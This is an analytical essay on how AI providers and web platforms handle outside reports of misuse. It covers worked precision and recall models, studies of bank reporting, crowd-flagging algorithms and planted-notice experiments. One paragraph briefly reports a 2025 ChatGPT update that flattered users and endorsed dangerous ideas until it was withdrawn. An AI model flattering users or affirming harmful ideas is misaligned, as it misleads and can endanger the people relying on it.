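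California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, is unusual in giving the public a channel specifically for AI incidents. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The report includes the date, a short plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public don't have to report incidents, and they aren't guaranteed a reply if they do.

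The threshold for a critical safety incident is very high. Such incidents include injuries or deaths resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that term by reference to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Someone who learned that a group had used a frontier model to help build a biological weapon would have a place to report it if harm on that scale followed. A fake advertisement, a romance scam or ordinary malware would fall far below the threshold.

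## Models of when reports carry information

A provider can meet every legal duty to process reports and still learn little from them. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people who are misusing its system. Outsiders can see the effects of 20% of this misuse, or 200 cases. They attribute half of those correctly and report a fifth of that half. The provider therefore gets 20 true reports, a recall of 2%. These numbers are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones for an AI provider.

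Outsiders also report innocent people. If they report 0.05% of the innocent accounts, about 500 false reports arrive along with the 20 true ones, and precision is 20 out of 520, or about 4%. If someone then organises 2,000 more false reports, precision falls to 0.8%.

The general formulas are:

- recall = v × a × r
- precision = T ÷ (T + F + C)

Here v is the share of misuse that outsiders can see, a is the share of visible misuse that they attribute correctly, and r is the share of correctly attributed misuse that they report. The number of true reports, T, is recall multiplied by the number of misusers. F is the number of innocent accounts multiplied by the share of them that outsiders report by mistake, and C is the number of coordinated false reports. For simplicity, each case of misuse belongs to a different account and draws at most one true report.

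### Which stage limits recall

Because recall is a product, it can never be higher than its smallest factor.

| Change to the example | True reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% |
| Outsiders attribute all visible misuse correctly | 40 | 4% |
| Outsiders report everything they attribute correctly | 100 | 10% |
| Both of these changes | 200 | 20% |
| Outsiders see all misuse, with the other shares unchanged | 100 | 10% |

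In this example, visibility and willingness to report limit recall equally, since both are 20%. But a provider can do much more about willingness, such as offering a simpler form and telling people what came of their reports. It can also improve attribution by marking its images. None of these measures makes a private conversation visible, so recall can't rise above 20% however good the reporting system becomes.

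The 20% is also an average over very different kinds of misuse. If the worst misuse is mostly private, reports will catch a smaller share of the harm than of the cases.

Prolific misusers give outsiders many chances to report them. If an account produces 50 fake pictures and each has an independent 2% chance of leading to a correct report, the chance of at least one such report is about 64%. Reporting should therefore be better at catching people who run a business on misuse than people who do it once.

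### What a precision of 4% means

These reports are quite informative even though their precision is only 4%. A misuser has a 2% chance of being reported and an innocent user has a 0.05% chance, so a report multiplies the odds of misuse by about 40. The 520 reported accounts include 20 misusers, while a random sample of 520 accounts would include about 0.5 on average.

Precision is low because innocent accounts outnumber those misusing the system 999 to 1. For half of the reports to be right, outsiders would have to report no more than about one innocent account in 50,000. People who are angry, hurried or confused are unlikely to be that careful.

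A report therefore justifies reviewing an account, but not suspending it automatically. Suspending every reported account in the example would punish about 500 innocent users to stop 20 misusers. At ten minutes per report, reviewers would spend a little over four hours for each case of misuse they found. With the 2,000 coordinated reports added, that would rise to 21 hours.

The damage from those 2,000 reports depends on how many accounts they name. If each names a different account, reviewers have 2,000 more accounts to check. Typical mass reporting targets one person, which adds only one account to check if the provider groups reports by account. The danger then is that the provider treats the number of complaints as evidence.

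### Estimating what both channels miss

A real provider doesn't know how many misusers it has, so it can't calculate recall this way. It can try to estimate the total by comparing two channels. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose internal monitoring finds 200 cases and outsiders report 20, with four cases on both lists. Monitoring found 20% of the cases that outsiders reported. If it also found 20% of the rest, its 200 cases are 20% of the total, which is 200 × 20 ÷ 4 = 1,000. The two channels together found 216 of these cases and missed 784. Before making this calculation, the provider must remove false reports and identify records that describe the same case.

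With so few cases, luck affects the estimate a lot. Even if the channels are independent, the overlap will be from one to seven about 95% of the time, which gives estimates from 4,000 down to about 570.

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) used this method on two lists of phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. Over 80 days, the lists captured about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses involved. An AI provider would similarly have to choose between counting accounts and counting operators, because one operator may run dozens of accounts. Reports could expose most of the operators while missing most of their accounts.

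The estimate depends on the two channels being independent, meaning that a case reported by outsiders is no more or less likely than any other to be on the monitoring list. If the overlap is eight cases instead of four, the estimate drops to 500, half the true number.

A provider could easily overestimate how much misuse its monitoring catches if it checks only the cases that outsiders report. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse, 200 of them visible to outsiders, and monitoring catches 40% of the visible cases but only 15% of the 800 hidden ones. It catches 200 cases in total (80 visible and 120 hidden). If outsiders report 20 cases, all of them visible, monitoring will have caught about eight of those. The provider would conclude that it was catching 40% of all misuse when it was catching 20%.

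Outside reports of AI misuse probably overlap with what providers find themselves. Crude misuse is probably easier for everyone to notice, and providers and outside researchers search some of the same places, such as public collections of malware. An outside report may also prompt an investigation that the provider later records as its own discovery.

The estimate can also be too high if outsiders mostly report what monitoring is worst at finding, because the overlap will then be too small. For example, a classifier might label the request for a picture of a pharmacist holding a box harmless, even though the pharmacist spots the fake at once. If there is no overlap, the formula gives no estimate.

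The provider could make separate estimates for different kinds of misuse. For the visible cases above, the estimate would be 80 × 20 ÷ 8 = 200, which is correct. But outsiders have reported none of the 800 hidden cases, so the provider has no second list to compare and can't estimate their number. Reviewing a random sample of accounts would solve this, because chance decides which accounts are in it. However, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only about ten misusers, and reviewers would have to read the conversations of thousands of innocent people to find them.

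Comparing lists is useful even when the estimate of the total is poor. A 2008 post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compared the lists of two companies that get phishing sites taken down. Sites stayed up about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them didn't know about them. The post estimated that the failure to share lists put $326 million a year at risk. In the invented example, 16 of the outsiders' 20 cases were new to the provider, which can count those 16 without knowing the total.

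### When silence is punishable

People may also send poor reports because they fear punishment for staying silent. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks, which must report customers they suspect of money laundering. The government fines banks for failing to report laundering that it later proves, but not for reporting honest customers.

In the model, a bank can pay to check a transaction. The check gives a signal that is usually right, and the bank then decides whether to file a report, at a small additional cost. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate.

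Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has about an 8% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has about a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that a check costs €20, a report costs €50, and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering.

- If the fine is below about €280,000, the bank would rather risk it than pay for checks.
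- If the fine is between about €280,000 and €4.5 million, the bank checks its transactions and reports the suspicious ones.
- If the fine is higher still, the bank reports everything, because even a tiny chance of such a fine costs more than €50.

When the bank reports every transaction, its reports carry no information, and the chance that a reported transaction is laundering is back to 1%. In Takáts's model this outcome is worse than having no fines, because the government catches no more launderers and the bank still pays for all the checks and reports. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall, a pattern Takáts calls an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics in which very high tax rates reduce tax revenue.

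Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason to hold back weak ones. He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which makes the same fine more threatening.

His evidence from the United States fits the model but doesn't prove it. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s, and reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and about 45,000 a year afterwards. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

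*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared inspected and uninspected banks in a sample of 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspections led banks to file about 18% more reports, including more high-risk ones, and the effect came mainly from inspections that ended in some action against the bank. The authorities did not choose banks for inspection at random, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments.

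*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found signs that Italian banks were reporting suspected money laundering on weaker evidence from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told them to rely more on their own judgement. The authorities dismissed 7.5% of the reports they analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009. The share fell to 4.0% by 2011, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute to a new computer system at the agency that receives the reports. They conclude that banks missed fewer launderers over the period, but they inferred this from their own model because nobody can count the missed cases.

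These results are compatible. Takáts expects moderate pressure to improve reporting and only excessive pressure to ruin it, and an 18% rise with no loss of quality suggests that the pressure from Italian inspections was not excessive.

This model does not describe most people who report AI misuse, because they are volunteers. A pharmacist who notices misuse, for example, faces no fine for staying silent. Charging volunteers a fee to report would be a mistake, because it would discourage the few who now do so. The model applies better to companies and professionals with a legal duty to report, and it gives lawmakers a reason for caution about extending that duty to outsiders.

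Takáts's result also depends on his assumption that a bank's report is only a yes or a no. A report of AI misuse can include an API key or the result of a watermark check, so a provider can still pick out the strong reports when there are many weak ones. Asking for such evidence should therefore protect against dilution, as long as people without it can still report.

A recent case involving AI shows that reports can be useless even when they aren't wrong. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information.

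Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, explains that Amazon had scanned its AI training data for matches with a database of known abuse images. Amazon was reporting on its own data, so its reports were neither third-party reports nor evidence of misuse. They may well have been accurate, but they gave investigators nothing to pursue. Amazon told NCMEC to expect this when it set up the channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC counted just over 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, so the headline total was a very misleading measure of misuse.

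### Learning whom to believe

A provider can also judge a report by its sender's record. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called Detective that does this for a social network. Users flag news items they think are fake, and experts have time to check only a few items each day. Detective estimates how often each user flags fake items and how often they flag genuine ones. It updates these estimates whenever an expert gives a verdict on an item the user has seen.

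A flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by the rate at which the user flags fake items divided by the rate at which they flag genuine ones. If 20% of items are fake, a flag from someone who flags 90% of fake items and 10% of genuine ones multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to 69%. A flag from a hostile user who flags 10% of fake items and 90% of genuine ones lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%. So once Detective has recognised a consistently hostile user, that user's flags are as informative as an honest expert's. Flags from people who flag fake and genuine items equally often carry no information.

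If the experts review only the items most likely to be fake, the algorithm might never learn which users are reliable. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that an algorithm which relies on a single best guess about each user can get stuck. It may keep following a user who is right slightly more than half the time and never discover that another is always right. Detective instead draws each user's rates at random from the values that are still plausible, so it sometimes treats untested users as reliable.

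Detective was tested on a real map of friendships among 4,039 Facebook users, with simulated news and flags. In each of 100 rounds, 25 news items appeared and experts checked five. Detective did nearly as well as a hypothetical algorithm given the correct labels in advance. It stayed effective even when most users were hostile, whereas an algorithm that gave every user's flags equal weight got worse as the hostile share grew.

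This result is encouraging, but the adversaries were easy to counter. Each one gave the wrong answer about 90% of the time, independently of the others and always from the same account. A real attacker could send accurate reports for months to earn trust and then lie about one target, or just open new accounts. Detective also treats each flag as separate evidence, so it would give too much weight to flags from a group acting on the same instructions.

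Independence matters even more when misuse is rare. If one account in 1,000 is involved in misuse, a user report as informative as the one above raises the probability to only about 0.9%. Three independent reports of that quality raise it to 42%, and four raise it to 87%. But if four friends report an account after reading the same angry post, their reports may be no more informative than one, and the probability could still be close to 0.9%.

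Most reporters also have too short a record for anyone to judge their accuracy. Moore and Clayton studied 3,798 people who had submitted suspected phishing sites to a public website or voted on whether the submissions were correct. Two anti-phishing organisations supplied about 125,000 of the submissions. The most active participants had voted over 100,000 times, but most had voted only a few times. Reporters who are accurate at first may not stay accurate. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn data which found that only a small number of users were consistently good at spotting fake accounts.

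Detective would need further changes to work for AI misuse. It learns from people who saw an item and didn't flag it, and a social network can identify those people. OpenAI doesn't know who saw the pharmacist's picture on Instagram, so Detective couldn't learn from the people who saw it and didn't report it. The method also needs a reliable verdict on some of the reports, which is hard to get when the question is whether someone consented.

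New reporters pose the most difficult problem. If a provider gives their reports little weight, an attacker gains little by opening new accounts, but the provider also discounts reports from most victims, who may only ever file one. Track records therefore work much better for hotlines, security companies and other frequent reporters than for victims. A provider could use track records to decide whose reports to read first, as long as it still reads the rest.

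### Finding patterns across reports

Reports that are too weak to act on individually may still be informative together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system should be able to report bad experiences to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. Its main model is VAERS, the US database of vaccine side effects. VAERS administrators look for illnesses that people report more often than expected, without trying to decide whether a vaccine caused each reported illness.

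In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) present a statistical test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. The test raises an alarm if the group's share of reports is more than a chosen multiple of its share of users. It can run after every new report, and it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm about any group.

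They tried the test on past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on its settings, the test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021. The researchers already knew which illness to look for, so the test might have been slower in practice.

A group can also be overrepresented in reports because its members are more likely to report harm. Dai and colleagues account for this by assuming a limit on how far a group's reporting rate can exceed the average. Suppose a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as the average. Its true risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which can't be verified from the reports.

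Dai and colleagues wrote about harm from a system's own behaviour, but a provider could adapt the test to misuse by comparing a product feature's share of reports with its share of use. A sudden excess of reports might reveal a weak safeguard or a new type of scam, even if no single report had enough detail to identify an account.

Applying the test requires deciding who or what to compare the reports with. For vaccines, the US government knows roughly how many people of each age received one. But fake nudes have no obvious population of possible victims, because anyone with a photograph online could be a victim, including people who have never used AI. Comparing product features avoids this problem, but only the provider has complete figures on their use, so an independent body would have to get those figures from the provider.

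False reports also weaken the signal. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that the provider has ten equally popular features and that all 20 true reports concern one of them. If the 500 false reports are spread evenly, that feature gets 70 of the 520 reports, or 13.5%, compared with an expected share of 10%. An alarm set at twice the expected share would not go off. If the 2,000 coordinated reports all named another feature, the alarm would go off for the wrong one. Such campaigns could fool an aggregated system as easily as an ordinary one unless the aggregated system removed linked reports first.

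Collecting reports in one place isn't enough to find patterns. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the company concerned and requires a response. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the database as a whole. An AI provider that only answers and closes each report individually could miss patterns in the same way.

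Informal aggregation of reports sometimes works. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of it flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. This was a fault rather than misuse, and it was unusually easy to notice because it affected so many people and the examples were entertaining to share. Dai and colleagues note that Reddit threads from about the same time, on severe delusions apparently linked to ChatGPT, led to no comparable response. They suspect that individual stories on Reddit were harder to recognize as a pattern than many similar posts on Twitter, though they acknowledge that the delusions were also a harder problem to fix.

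A single report is more useful than an excess of reports when the misuse is rare or the evidence is specific. One API key found in malware can lead a provider to the account behind it, so there is no good reason to wait for 34 similar reports. The same is true of a credible warning that someone is using a chatbot to plan a murder. An excess of reports about an image generator may justify stronger safeguards, but the provider can't tell from it whose account to close.

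## Experiments with planted notices

When a provider gets 20 true reports mixed in with 500 false ones, outsiders usually can't tell how well it separates them, because they don't know which ones are true. Researchers can get around this by sending their own notices about pages they created. They know which of these notices are true, so they can check whether the provider responds correctly.

### Complaints about books nobody owns

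In 2003 the Oxford researchers Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two web pages, one hosted in Britain and one in the United States. Both pages stated that the text dated from 1869 and was in the public domain. The researchers then complained to both hosts that the pages infringed copyright, using a free Hotmail address and the name of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation.

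According to *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004), the British host removed the page within 24 hours. The American host first asked the complainant to declare good faith under penalty of perjury, and the researchers stopped there because the declaration would have been a lie. Nothing suggested that anyone at either host had looked at the page, and the American host might well have removed the text if the researchers had signed. *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (Ahlert, 2004) objected to badly drafted rules that shift the whole burden of regulation on to unaccountable private actors. The experiment suggests that having to swear to a complaint deters some false ones, but it tested only one host in each country, so it can't separate the effect of the law from the habits of the two companies.

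Nas, of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version in 2004 with ten Dutch internet providers. This time the text was by the Dutch writer Multatuli. Its first line gave the date, 1871, and its last line said the work was in the public domain. A few weeks after the text went up, a "legal advisor" to an invented E.D. Dekkers society complained to each provider from a Hotmail account. The customer who had supposedly posted the text never answered questions, because Nas wanted to see what the providers would decide on their own.

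Seven of the ten providers removed the page. One did so in less than three hours, telling the complainant that it normally wanted a written notice with proof but had made an exception. Another sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked, and removed the page three days later. Two providers required a questionnaire about the complainant's identity and evidence. Nas filled it in with a false address, the telephone number of Rotterdam city hall and no new argument, and both providers accepted it.

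Of the providers that left the page up, XS4ALL looked at it and had a lawyer point out when the author had died, UPC doubted that the complainant represented anyone, and Freeler never dealt with the complaint. Only one of the ten providers visibly judged the merits, so the 70% removal rate overstates how careful the group was.

A test of ten hand-picked providers gives only a rough removal rate. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, seven removals would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Many real customers would also have answered the complaint. Because every complaint was false, the experiment measures only over-removal, and a host that ignored all complaints would have got a perfect score.

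AI companies are probably prone to the same inattention. Nas's providers received the decisive evidence in a single line of text, and most of them didn't read it. An AI company investigating a reported account may have better evidence in the account's conversations, but somebody still has to read them. Asking reporters for their identity and evidence won't stop many false reports if nobody checks the answers.

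### Why hosts give in and users give up

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, report that every field test up to 2022 had found that providers comply too readily with false notices. They built a laboratory game to test whether incentives alone could produce this behaviour and whether different incentives would change it.

In one experiment, 148 paid students at Tilburg University played a game in pairs. One student played the provider and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a way through. A yes represented taking content down, and a no represented keeping it. Half of the mazes had a solution. The other student played the content's creator and had 30 seconds to study the maze. The game never mentioned websites or takedowns, so opinions about censorship were unlikely to influence the players.

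The payoffs imitated notice and takedown. Each player started a round with ten tokens, and a takedown cost the creator four. Each time the provider wrongly kept something, its risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A wrongful takedown carried no such penalty. The creator could pay two tokens to object, but an objection had only a 25% chance of taking effect. If it did, the provider had to reverse the decision or lose one token.

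A provider who knows nothing about the maze has a 50% chance of being wrong to keep the content. Keeping it therefore costs 0.5 × 10% × about 50 tokens, or 2.5 tokens on average, while a takedown costs at most a quarter of a token. The creator can also expect to lose tokens by objecting, because an objection costs two tokens and would win back only 25% × 4 = 1 token on average, even if the provider always backed down.

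The students worked this out as they played. Providers made the wrong decision 28% of the time in the first 15 rounds and 42% of the time in the last 15. In those last 15 rounds, 72% of their errors were wrongful takedowns. Creators contested 20% of takedowns at first and 12% later.

About half of the students played their last 15 rounds with an outside appeal body. A creator whose objection had failed could pay five tokens for a ruling. If the creator won, the content went back up and the provider paid the creator eight tokens. This made appeals worthwhile for creators who were fairly sure they were right.

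| Last 15 rounds | Without appeals | With appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Provider wrongly took content down | 30% of decisions | 19% |
| Provider wrongly kept content | 12% of decisions | 18% |
| Creator contested a takedown | 12% of takedowns | 44% |
| Final outcome was correct | 58% of cases | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from the rulings on appeals. Creators appealed in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58. Providers' first decisions became more accurate only on easy mazes, where they were right 74% of the time with appeals and 61% without. On hard mazes they were right about 55% of the time either way, since a better incentive doesn't help much if the reviewer has no time to find the answer.

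Nobody in the game played the victim, and creators hardly ever objected when a provider wrongly kept their content, so most of the errors left at the end were probably content that should have been removed. A real system needs to let reporters appeal too, as the DSA does. Unlike the game's appeal body, the DSA's out-of-court bodies can make mistakes and can't bind a platform, so they would probably achieve a smaller rise than the one from 58% to 75% in the game.

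If web hosts faced no penalty for keeping content, ignoring a notice would be their easiest response. AI companies may face no such penalty, so they may not over-remove as web hosts do.

### The same nude pictures, reported two ways

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X handled reports with and without legal backing. They used an image generator to make five nude pictures, each of a different invented woman who looked between her mid-twenties and mid-thirties, and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, 50 posts in total, with popular pornographic hashtags. They used another five accounts, one in the name of each woman, to report the posts.

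The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting the posts, to give X a chance to find them itself. X allows adult nudity if the people shown consented, so a nude picture alone would not have given it much reason to act.

The researchers reported 25 of the posts, from five accounts, as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit. They reported the other 25, which showed the same five pictures, as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The nudity reports began "This is a photo of me", and the copyright reports began "I own the copyright to this photo". Both said that the woman did not consent to the post and wanted X to remove it immediately. The copyright reports also included extra legal wording, because X had asked for more information after receiving a shorter version in a trial run.

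X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 in the nudity group during the three weeks the researchers watched. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group, while the five in the nudity group received neither a penalty nor a notification. X's policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posted such material.

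The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. X removed all the copyright-reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made only about five separate decisions per group. Even then, a split of five out of five against none out of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The merits of the reports do not easily explain this gap. X's rules banned exactly what the nudity reports described, so reviewers who cared about the merits should have preferred them. The copyright claims were false, since the women who made them did not exist, yet X accepted every one. In that respect the audit resembles Nas's experiment.

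Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the law. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its protection from liability, and at the time of the audit, no federal law imposed a similar risk for ignoring a report of intimate images. This is the most plausible explanation, but the two groups differed in other ways. The nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, so some reports may have failed an identity check. The researchers also filed the nudity reports about a week earlier. And X was receiving more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so it presumably had staff and software ready for them, though that may itself be a result of the law.

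Like the pharmacist, most victims of AI fakes can't use this fast route, because they don't own the copyright in the picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, call the DMCA one of the most powerful tools for removing intimate images but consider it ineffective for that purpose, because lawmakers designed it to protect copyright holders. Filing a notice can also be dangerous, because X passes the reporter's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the person she is afraid of.

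These results describe X in 2024, before the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform that fails to comply now risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that X has since added an in-app option for reporting content under the Act. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that all the major platforms have set up ways to request removal, but that advocates still can't see how the platforms decide what to remove.

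Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit since the duty began, though one would be well worth doing. If legal force explains the gap, X should now remove the pictures quickly when a report cites the Act, but might still ignore a report that cites only X's own rules. A repeat should also include false requests about lawful pictures, because Li worries about what else fast mandatory removal will take down. Researchers would face the problem that stopped the Oxford group in 2003, though, because they would have to sign legal statements on behalf of women who don't exist.

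The audit covered one company, and others may take their own rules more seriously. Still, the results are a reason not to treat an AI provider's published policy as evidence of how the provider handles reports. A reporter who can honestly cite a law should probably do so.

### What makes people clean up malware

Researchers have run randomised trials of reports about infected websites. The infections are real, but the researchers can check them, so they still know that their reports are right. The people who receive the reports are often victims themselves, because many of these sites belong to owners who were hacked.

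*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) compared the effects of sending detailed malware reports, minimal reports, and no report. Detailed reports got sites cleaned faster, while minimal reports worked about as well as sending none.

A later trial tested whether it matters who sends the report. Between December 2014 and February 2015, researchers sent 480 reports to hosting providers and website owners about sites infected with malware called Asprox. Each report came from a private individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. A control group of infected sites got no report. The detailed reports significantly increased clean-up, but the researchers found no evidence that reports from more reputable senders increased it more.

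This is somewhat encouraging for ordinary people who report misuse, but a trial of this size could miss a small effect. More importantly, a website owner who gets a detailed malware report can check the site, so they have less need to trust the sender. An AI company can check a report about an API key in much the same way, but it can't check whether the pharmacist in Ghent agreed to appear in an advertisement. The sender's reputation may matter much more in that kind of report.

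Studies without random assignment also suggest that detailed reports work better, but they are harder to interpret. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026) examined video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, and the researchers passed their findings to publishers. Of the 14 publishers' teams that responded, three wanted only direct evidence of infringement, such as the link, without any context. Telegram removed a median of 12.7% of the reported posts for those publishers and 31.4% for publishers that valued the context. The researchers don't claim that the context caused the difference, and publishers that want more information may pursue pirates harder. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) has a similar problem, because it studied hosts that had asked for the data and were probably keener than most to act on it.

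The lesson for AI providers is to ask for details they can use to check a report, such as the original file or the full text of a malicious script. This helps security researchers more than it helps victims, who often have only a screenshot.

### Ordinary and trusted channels under the EU's hate-speech code

The largest set of test notices comes from the European Union. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct that committed them to reviewing most hate-speech reports within 24 hours (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*). To check compliance, the European Commission runs monitoring rounds in which outside organisations report posts they consider illegal and record how the companies respond.

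In spring 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices, 2,765 through channels open to all users and 869 through channels reserved for trusted flaggers, according to the European Commission's *Seventh evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2022). Companies removed 63.6% of the reported content on average. The Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows that they reviewed 64.4% of the notices within 24 hours, down from 90.4% in 2020.

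INACH's *Fact sheet No. 6*, from a network of groups against online hate, calls the trusted channel essential for getting illegal hate speech off Facebook. But the monitoring rounds can't measure how much difference the channel makes, because nobody assigns posts to channels at random. The channel will look more effective than it is if an organisation saves it for the worst posts, and less effective if the organisation uses it for posts that a platform has already refused to remove. Only organisations with trusted status can use the channel, so they may also differ in skill from other senders.

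This would be easy to fix. Each organisation with access to both channels could collect a batch of posts and flip a coin to decide which channel to send each one through.

When a company leaves a reported post up, either the company or the organisation that reported it may be wrong about whether the post is illegal, and randomisation wouldn't settle which. In the 2025 round of EU monitoring, companies removed 60.6% of the content in 3,356 notices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code* says that a significant share of the reports were disputed or classed as erroneous, partly because monitors had misused the reporting channels. The results that INACH published with its partners differ significantly from the official ones,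 according to its *Digest Bulletin* (2026). The 60.6% also can't be compared with the 2022 figure, because the Commission had changed its method, as it explains in *First results published under revised Code of Conduct*.

Companies may also behave better during official monitoring. According to EUbusiness, an EU-funded project used a very similar method outside the period of the fifth round and found that removal rates at some companies were lower, in some cases slightly and in others significantly. Nas avoided this problem by not telling the companies about the tests, as did Li and colleagues. A regulator that wants to know how AI companies treat outside reports should likewise send some test reports unannounced.

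### The cases nobody reports

Planted cases can't show how often people notice real misuse, because the researchers already know about the cases they report. In the invented example of 1,000 misusers, an experiment can help show whether a provider would act on the 20 true reports, but not whether outsiders would have sent 20 reports or 200.

To avoid spreading the pictures, Li and colleagues used accounts with few followers and did not promote the posts, which averaged about eight views in three weeks. Bystanders therefore had almost no chance to report them. In real cases, a fake nude posted to humiliate a classmate may reach everyone she knows in an afternoon, or circulate for months in a group she has never heard of.

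Searching for real cases could help estimate how often victims report misuse. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, and pages about 22 members that linked to AI tools for making such images. Researchers could ask the members which of these pages they had known about and which they had reported. The answers would give a rough reporting rate for one group, although politicians, unlike most victims, have staff who look out for such things.

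Shultz and colleagues also found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, and that EU rules depend on victims to find the images and report them. Experiments with X or with large Dutch providers can't show how such sites would respond. Some exist to publish this material, and their operators have little reason to answer a complaint.

Researchers could at least test whether an AI company can trace an account from a stranger's report. They could use their own account to make a fake advertisement showing a colleague who had secretly agreed to take part, and post it on another service. The colleague would then send the company only what a stranger would have, perhaps a link and a screenshot. If the company found the account, that would be encouraging for people like the pharmacist in Ghent. But the experiment could not test whether such people would learn of the advertisement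 in the first place. The pharmacist could report hers only because a customer happened to recognise her.

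## Audits of copyright takedown notices

Planted notices can show how a company treats false reports, but researchers have to audit real reports to learn how many are false. Copyright takedown notices have the longest record of such audits because Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive formerly called Chilling Effects.

A single notice can contain thousands of requests, each with a work and a web address, so auditors usually draw a random sample of requests. A reviewer opens each sampled address, compares what is there with the work the sender claims, and records any defects. These can be factual, such as a link to a different film, or legal, such as a complaint that is really about a trademark. The reviewer needs no help from the company or the sender, because the notice and the target are both public.

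Lumen's archive is lopsided because companies choose whether to contribute. Google had received 99.4% of the notices in the archive from the six months that the best-documented audit covered, and it does not contribute the notices it receives for YouTube.

### What the companies said

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) begins with surveys and interviews of 29 online services and six large senders of notices, including copyright owners and the agencies they hire to find infringing copies. Most of the services still had people read the notices, and nine received fewer than 100 a year. Others received too many for people to read, including one that went from under ten notices a month in about 2009 to more than a million requests a month. These high-volume services let software handle most requests, and some let favoured senders remove material directly.

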